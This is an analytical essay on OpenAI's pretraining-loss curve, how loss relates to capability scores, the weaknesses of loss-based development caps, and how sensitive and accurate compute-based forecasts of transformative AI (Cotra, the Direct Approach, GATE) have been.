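The first line smooths out uneven declines in loss. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is more than three and a half years of decline at 0.022 a year. As thezvi points out, pretraining then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose lower loss thezvi attributes to its size. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

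One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and use computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but thinks Cotra and Denain should have included it as the explanation to beat.

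A rough calculation supports gw. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given loss on this code follows the exponent from the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, so that it grows as the reducible loss to the power −5.6. Starting from a loss of 0.90, each slope then implies a yearly growth in effective compute, which depends on the irreducible loss:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth implied by a fall of 0.022 a year | Growth implied by a fall of 0.156 a year |
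|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15× | 2.9× |
| 0.22 | 1.2× | 4.3× |
| 0.60 | 1.5× | 61× |

The value of 0.22 comes from fitting the Chinchilla formula in Luo and colleagues' experiments on code, and 0.60 is deliberately high. With either of the lower values, the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute is more than enough to explain the fast decline of 2026, even without better algorithms, and the slow years then need explaining. With the high value, 2026 looks like a real leap in efficiency. The exponent comes from web text and may not suit code, and OpenAI has published neither an irreducible loss nor the compute behind each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle whether 2026 was a leap in efficiency.

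AI may also have sped up the research. Pachocki expects that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute. This explanation and gw's imply different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow once it has used its backlog, whereas faster research could keep the decline steep or make it steeper. A few models released within months of each other are too little evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

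Measured capability also did not change pace when loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible reason, which METR researchers published on 5 December as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than their usual reports. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which may explain why OpenAI's perplexity departed from its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and another capability index did not. For example, a better base model that makes poorer use of long reasoning might score no higher than the trend predicts.

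OpenAI's progress on the ECI accelerated in 2024 while its loss was nearly flat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) links the acceleration to reasoning models. The 2026 break was the opposite case, visible in loss but not in the ECI, so a forecaster who tracked only one of the two measures would have missed one of these changes.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Pachocki had also proposed limiting development based on perplexity and other measurements, but Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: it misses gains from reinforcement learning (RL), developers can shift it through their choice of training set-up or test format, and a limit would push them towards more RL, which could be more dangerous.

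For the first objection, Kaplan compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
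| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

(The Claude losses come from Anthropic's own test data, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's.)

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. It also beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points although GPT-4.5 was the better predictor. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, draws the practical conclusion that a limit on loss could stop the weaker model and let the stronger one through. A limit of 0.89 would have done exactly that with GPT-4.5 and o3.

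The same figures also provide some evidence that lower loss improves capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither was a reasoning model. If the whole gain came from pretraining, each 0.01-nat reduction in loss added about 3.6 points, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 was equivalent to a reduction of about 0.06 nats. OpenAI's loss would have taken 2.8 years to fall that far at the earlier rate but less than five months at the 2026 rate. A slope from two models is very uncertain, and GPT-4.5 probably also benefited from better post-training. Still, the estimate suggests why RL could account for most of OpenAI's visible progress in 2024 and why pretraining might account for much more of it in 2026.

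Anthropic built the AECI by adapting Epoch AI's method and adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI, because relatively few results connect Anthropic's internal data to the public data. This hardly affects the conclusion about o3 and GPT-4o, since a 22-point gap is too large for a few missing tests to explain. The 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, however, is less exact than it appears.

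Loss and capability have also moved together at Anthropic. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. One model can't show how much of the higher score came from the lower loss, since Anthropic may also have changed its RL.

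### Progress at a fixed loss

The pairs Kaplan chose show that loss can miss large gains, but they can't show how large the gains usually are. Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Because anyone can download these models, he could measure all their losses on the same text and correct for their tokenizers. He fitted

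ECI score = a − b × L + c × t

where L is the base model's log-perplexity and t is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss, which he put at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result also held for the leading companies.

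The c × t term is the important one for a forecast. Solving the formula for loss shows that the loss at which models reach a chosen score rises by c/b each year. A forecaster who observes that models with a loss of 0.76 can do a certain job should expect later models to do it at a higher loss. Any fixed loss threshold therefore gives dates that are too late, and the error grows with the length of the forecast.

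Claude Fable 5.2 holds the ECI record at 174, 26 points short of 200. Closing that gap would take two years at 13.3 points a year, or 3.8 years at 6.9 points a year, the rate with no further fall in loss. These estimates apply rates from open-weight models to closed frontier models, and Ivanov is unsure that the rates transfer.

Kaplan's examples suggest that the rate isn't constant. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so OpenAI gained 22 points at nearly equal loss in 11 months, or 24 a year. The three Sonnets gained 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year. Even allowing for the different index, both rates are well above Ivanov's 6.9, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were introducing large-scale RL for reasoning during those months, while every model in his sample already had it. If so, his estimate is the better guide to progress after that transition, provided training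 methods don't change comparably again.

The 52% figure is approximate because the sample is small. Restricting the sample to models from a single developer can change the estimate considerably, though 52% stays within the error bars of those restricted fits. Ivanov also warns that under a cap, RL and inference compute would be the only ways left to improve a model, so developers might find larger gains at fixed loss than they did when they could also improve pretraining.

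### Tokenizers, code, small samples and gaming

OpenAI's newer tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o, may account for part of the flat stretch. If it splits the held-out code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is equivalent to 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. That change alone can't explain the fall in 2026, because it affects every later model that uses the same tokenizer. A second change could, but the new tokenizer would have to produce 18% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with no better prediction.

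Loss is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Without adjustment, Anthropic's models would look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff quickly replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Measuring loss per byte removes most of the difference, but the companies would also need to use the same text, and each currently uses its own.

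For that reason Kaplan compares only the slopes of the two curves, which Faisal (2026) calls their shapes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. But the slopes also depend on the tokenizer. If one company's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens from the same text, it will measure a decline of 0.12 a year where another company measures 0.156. The ratio of a company's slope after a break to its slope before the break avoids this problem, as long as the company keeps the same tokenizer and test data.

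Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of OpenAI measuring loss on code, since recent models train with more emphasis on code. Their loss on code could fall quickly while their predictions of other text improved much less. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Ivanov's results count somewhat against it. He measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. But he didn't test OpenAI's models, so the break could still be steeper on code than on other text. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same 13 models' losses on other kinds of recent text.

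The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. If surprisal varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and tokens are independent, the standard error of the average is 2/√n for n tokens. An error of 0.01 needs 40,000 tokens, and an error of 0.002, the difference between GPT-4o and o3, needs a million. Measuring both models on the same tokens reduces the error in the difference, while the similarity of tokens within a file increases it. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.14, but it could easily reorder models whose losses differ in the third decimal place. This does not undermine Kaplan's argument, which needs only approximate equality. The small size would matter more if the set covered only a few kinds of programming, because adding tokens of the same kinds would not make it representative.

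Developers could also manipulate loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging perplexity on a known dataset would be trivial, but considers pretraining perplexity harder to game than most other plausible measures.

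This objection is much stronger against a limit than against the data published so far. A developer subject to a limit would want its loss to look high, but OpenAI trained most of these models before anyone had proposed one. Kaplan predicts that a limit would shift effort towards RL. Capability would then rise faster at each level of loss, making past data on the two a worse guide for forecasters. Lorica notes that developers could also get around a limit by using the waiting time to find better training methods.

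### Which abilities appear at which loss

Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. This is true, but partly because the test data are private and outsiders first saw the scale in November 2026. Forecasters had made related predictions on other scales. In 2020, for example, Finnveden predicted how benchmark accuracy would rise as GPT-style models' loss fell. His method worked for tests on which models already scored above chance. Yudkowsky's remark applies more strongly to abilities that no model had yet shown, which included new mathematics until 2026.

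Pachocki's loss figure of 0.76 for groundbreaking mathematics was therefore observed after a system had produced the mathematics. The figure also describes a base model, whereas that system had gone through further training. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. o3 far surpassed GPT-4o even though the two had the same loss, so a model at 0.76 with the RL methods of 2024 might not have produced the result, and a model at 0.80 with better methods might have, but OpenAI's data don't test either possibility.

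Anyone with access to the losses can check when a model enters the predicted range of 0.68 to 0.70. But Pachocki writes of the capabilities he expects there that "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that current tests may not cover them. He extrapolates from recent progress and gives no formula that singles out this range. The range includes 0.693, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2, but that value has no special meaning for capability because a different tokenizer would give the same model a different loss.

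When models reach the range depends mostly on how one interprets the break. A fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take five to six months at the rate since February 2026, or 2.7 to 3.6 years at the earlier rate. If the recent fall was a delayed catch-up, the average rate since GPT-4 may be a better guide. Loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, and at that pace models would reach the range in 1.4 to 1.9 years. Capabilities of the kind Pachocki expects could arrive before any of these dates, because RL and inference compute keep improving models even when their loss stays the same.

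## How sensitive the forecasts are and how they have fared

Every method of linking compute to capability requires the forecaster to choose at least one number. An error in that number can shift the forecast date by a few months or by more than a decade, depending on how the number is used in the calculation.

### The free numbers side by side

The table shows how far each main choice moves the date if effective compute grows steadily by a factor of 4 or 10 a year. For effective horizon length, k and the slowdown factor, the range is the middle 70% of the forecasters' distribution. For horizon length, this combines Cotra's three ranges using her weights. The scaling exponent β varies by one standard deviation either side of Epoch AI's central value, with k held at 10,000 and the slowdown at 50. The task horizon runs from METR's suggestion of one month to the upper end of Lifland's interval.

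| Free number | Range | Effect on compute of a tenfold increase | Orders of magnitude spanned | Years at 4× | Years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon length | 29 seconds to 130 days | 10× | 5.6 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| k-performance | 3,129 to 141,714 tokens | 400,000× to 3 million× | 9.3 to 10.7 | 15 to 18 | 9.3 to 10.7 |
| Slowdown factor | 9.85 to 289 | Divides by the same factors | 8.2 to 9.5 | 14 to 16 | 8.2 to 9.5 |
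| Scaling exponent β | 0.23 to 0.33 | Not applicable | 6.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Task horizon | 1 month to 1,200 years | About 10× | 4.2 | 6.9 | 4.2 |

Varying k across its range moves the forecast date almost twice as far as varying the horizon length, even though the range for k covers a factor of only 45 and the range for horizon length a factor of nearly 400,000. Compute rises in proportion to the horizon, because a longer horizon makes each training sample longer, but it rises as roughly the sixth power of k, because a higher k reduces the gap in loss that a model may have. If compute grows tenfold a year, fixing the date to within a year requires knowing the horizon to within a factor of 10 and k to within a factor of 1.4 or 1.5.

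The slowdown factor has the same exponent as k but with the opposite sign, so only the ratio of k to the slowdown matters. If both are twice as large as Epoch AI thought, the requirement doesn't change.

The last row needs an extra assumption because a capability trend gives a date but not an amount of compute. METR's task horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year. The row is based on the assumption that effective compute has grown at about the same rate, so that a tenfold longer horizon has come with about ten times the compute, and that this will continue. If effective compute has instead grown thirtyfold a year, as Epoch AI's estimates from the ECI imply, the range spans about 6 orders of magnitude.

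The delay from doubling a threshold depends on the model. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling k delays the date by about three years, while doubling Cotra's horizon length delays it by six months. Doubling the required task horizon delays the date by one doubling time, which is four months at the recent pace and seven at the older one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the earlier illustration, raising the threshold from one month to two adds 2.7 months, and raising it from 1,200 years to 2,400 adds only 19 days.

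On the ECI, doubling is meaningful only for the distance between the current record and a threshold. At 14 points a year, a threshold 26 points above the record is just under two years away, and one 52 points above it is 3.7 years away.

Forecasts based on capability trends are therefore less sensitive to the threshold than the Direct Approach is to k. Their dates are more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because the threshold could measure the wrong ability. A model might reach any time horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to run a research project.

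### Growth in effective compute, forecast and actual

Each forecast also depends on how fast effective compute grows, which can be checked against past data. Astral Codex Ten draws on John Crox's 2025 report card for Davidson's takeoff model, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's report. All figures are yearly multiples.

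| Input | Cotra and Davidson | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | Nearly right | Grew about as forecast |
| FLOP per dollar | Nearly right | Grew about as forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Contributed to growth |
| Physical compute (product of the above) | About 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 3.6× forecast is higher than the 2.5× implied by Cotra's long-run assumptions, probably because she expected spending to rise fastest before 2025. It was still too low by a factor of three every year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error.

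Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. In that study, the best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required had halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7× improvement per year. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers could work directly on a benchmark but could not yet measure the compute needed to train a transformative model. She also thought that reducing this compute might require solving several separate problems.

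That adjustment explains just under a third of the error in algorithms. The rest comes from the source's estimate of 1.7× a year, which was far below 3.0×. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while many remained to be found at the frontier. Six years at 3× is a gain of about 730-fold, already most of the 1,000-fold maximum Cotra set for her medium-horizon hypothesis.

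Other forecasters made the same mistake. Hadshar ran the Direct Approach with answers from a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by 1.2× to 1.6× a year and experts by 1.4× to 1.7×. The question was about image classification, so it isn't an exact match. The spending forecasts were further off. Superforecasters expected the cost of the largest training run to grow 6% to 11% a year and experts 6% to 20%, but Epoch AI puts the actual growth in training costs at 250% a year (3.5×). Spending growth also explained more of the gap between their dates and Epoch AI's than any other input, so the medians of 2065 and 2052 depended largely on a slowdown that did not happen.

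Epoch AI initially assumed a rate of 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023 it raised this to between 146% and 246%, and also raised its rate for algorithms. These changes and some smaller corrections moved its model's median forecast for TAI from 2036 to 2029. The updated model gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

Astral Codex Ten also reports a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, that the range of dates in Cotra's model was too narrow because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute, and distributions only for other inputs. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. A distribution for algorithmic progress from 1.3× to 3× would have given early dates much more weight, even with the same anchors.

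The 3.0× outcome is also an estimate and may be low. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10×. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, a 60% share would mean algorithms improve almost sevenfold a year. As Ho noted, the measurement also depends on the size of the training run. But in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies remeasure their progress every few months at close to their current scale, which would keep this distortion small in their own figures.

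### How much of the error came from the bridge

When Crox put the actual growth rates into Davidson's model and kept the compute requirement unchanged, the median date moved 13 years earlier, from 2043 to 2030.

A rough version of the same test works for Cotra's forecast. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the median of her distribution was about 10^35, which is 12 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 2.5× a year, it reaches that level after 30 years, in 2050, her published median date. If it grows 10.7× a year, it gets there around 2032. The table repeats the calculation for her three horizon hypotheses, ignoring her limits on spending and algorithms.

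| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date at 2.5× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2040 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2058 | 2035 |

Faster growth makes the forecast dates earlier and closer together. The short-horizon and long-horizon dates are 18 years apart at Cotra's growth rate and about 7 years apart at the actual rate. The choice of horizon therefore matters much less than it seemed to in 2020. Astral Codex Ten goes too far in arguing that it hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress, because 7 of the 12 orders of magnitude lie between the two hypotheses.

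None of this shows whether the compute requirement was right. Forecasters can check a growth rate every year, but they can confirm the requirement only when someone trains a transformative model. Until then, the evidence can only rule out values that are too low. People would also have to agree on when that had happened, which is harder now that models produce important mathematics but the economy has not yet changed on the scale of the industrial revolution.

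Astral Codex Ten confuses Cotra's effective horizon length with METR's task horizon. It considers the "seconds" hypothesis ruled out because METR has found that models already do tasks that take people hours, and it expects that AGI will not need years either. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token and can now work for hours are, if anything, evidence for Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis.

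### Frontier training runs against the requirements

The gap between recent models and the predicted requirements depends on how much compute those models took to train, which developers usually keep secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less. He added that outsiders generally overestimate the figure and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

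backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that later training methods gave a threefold gain in efficiency, in which case a new model at the same level would need about 10^26 FLOP.

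A fair comparison has to count the algorithmic progress made between each forecast and 2026. The next table does this for a run of 10^26 FLOP, first with algorithms improving 3× a year and then with Ho's 10× a year. The Direct Approach rows use k = 10,000 and a slowdown of 50.

| Predicted requirement | FLOP | Algorithms of | Factor still missing at 3× | Factor still missing at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
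| Cotra, lifetime | 10^28 | 2020 | None | None |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^31 | 2020 | 140 | None |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2020 | 410,000 | 300 |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10^38 | 2020 | 1.4 billion | 1 million |
| Direct Approach, 2024 refit | 6 × 10^30 | 2022 | 740 | 6 |
| Direct Approach, 2022 constants | 7 × 10^32 | 2022 | 86,000 | 700 |

A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, would divide each missing factor by five. The 3× column is the better guide for the Direct Approach, because the Direct Approach's requirement is a level of pretraining loss, whereas Ho's figure includes gains from training after pretraining.

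Whether software progress is 3× or 10× a year, models have passed the median of the lifetime anchor, the lowest of Cotra's anchors. If none of them is transformative, that counts against this anchor, to which she gave only 5%. The record could next test the short-horizon hypothesis. If software progress is 10× a year, models passed its median some time ago, and the absence of TAI would be mild evidence against it, but at 3× they are still two orders of magnitude short. Today's effective compute is uncertain by a factor of over a thousand in 2020 terms, which is one of the main obstacles to judging the bridge from loss to capability.

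McCandlish's disclosure mostly changes how forecasters divide progress between hardware and software. Suppose a forecaster assumed that a frontier Claude model took 10^27 FLOP to train, then learns that it took 10^26. The model is as capable as before, so its algorithms must be ten times as efficient as the forecaster had thought. Effective compute and the distance to the requirement stay the same, but the projection now rests more on software and less on the growth of training runs.

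According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, as AI makes research more productive. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If runs did stay at that size, algorithmic progress alone would have to close the gap to the medium-horizon requirement. That would take about 12 more years at 3× a year, or two and a half at 10×.

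Spending on compute has also become a poor guide to the size of a training run. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3× a year. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. At 40% of full speed, about 8,300 of them could do 10^26 FLOP in a year. They would cost $250 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual rate of spending. The company could therefore afford a far larger run, and a forecaster who projects training compute from total spending could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

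### GATE and the share of work automated

All these comparisons treat TAI as a single threshold. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, replaced it with a gradual curve. GATE is Epoch AI's model of how AI and the economy affect each other, and it follows Davidson in asking what share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Between a starting point and full automation, the share is

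f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

Here f₀ is the share already automated, T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and Δ is the "FLOP gap", the number of orders of magnitude between the start of the curve and T. C is the compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards for inference. For example, if inference compute increases a hundredfold and two orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to one of training compute, a run of 10^30 FLOP counts as 10^31.

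Suppose AI already does 10% of tasks, T is 10^36 FLOP and Δ is 4. Automation then rises from 10% at 10^32 FLOP to 55% at 10^34 and 100% at 10^36, gaining 22.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. If Δ is 8, the rise starts at 10^28 and each tenfold increase adds only about 11 points.

If compute grows tenfold each year, raising T by an order of magnitude delays the whole curve by a year. Raising the gap Δ with T fixed makes the transition start earlier but end at the same time, so that it lasts, for example, eight years instead of four. Erdil and colleagues write that the gap mainly affects how quickly automation proceeds once compute crosses the starting point, with a small gap making it rapid and a large one making it gradual. They also write that a large gap requires much more compute before automation accelerates, but under their formula this is true only if the user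 holds the starting point fixed and lets T rise.

Compute doesn't grow at a constant rate in GATE, however. Automation raises output, and a hypothetical planner reinvests part of that output in chips and research. An error in T or Δ therefore also changes how fast compute grows, so the simple conversion from orders of magnitude to years is no longer exact.

The share of tasks automated is only an indirect measure of economic transformation, because tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, unlimited labour on a third of tasks multiplies output by only 2.25. By the same formula, output rises ninefold with unlimited labour on two thirds of tasks, and a hundredfold with 90%. So a forecaster who uses GATE to date TAI has to choose a share of tasks as well as T and Δ, and the result also depends on how well some kinds of work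 can replace others.

Erdil and colleagues call the compute requirement for automation highly uncertain, and warn that testing many values cannot correct for what the model leaves out. Data shortages could delay automation, and limits on how fast chips exchange data could severely restrict training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is at least 3,000 times the top of that range, so under such a limit only better algorithms could make it achievable.

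GATE also has an optional setting in which the planner doesn't know the true curve. The planner considers several curves, one of which leads to full automation while the others level off at some lower share. Erdil and colleagues include only curves that are identical at first, because observations would quickly eliminate any others. Uncertainty makes the planner invest less or later, which slows automation even if the true curve has no ceiling. Forecasters face the same difficulty with real data. If automation reached 30% of tasks on schedule, they could better estimate where the curve starts and how steep it is, but they still couldn't tell whether it would stop at 60%.
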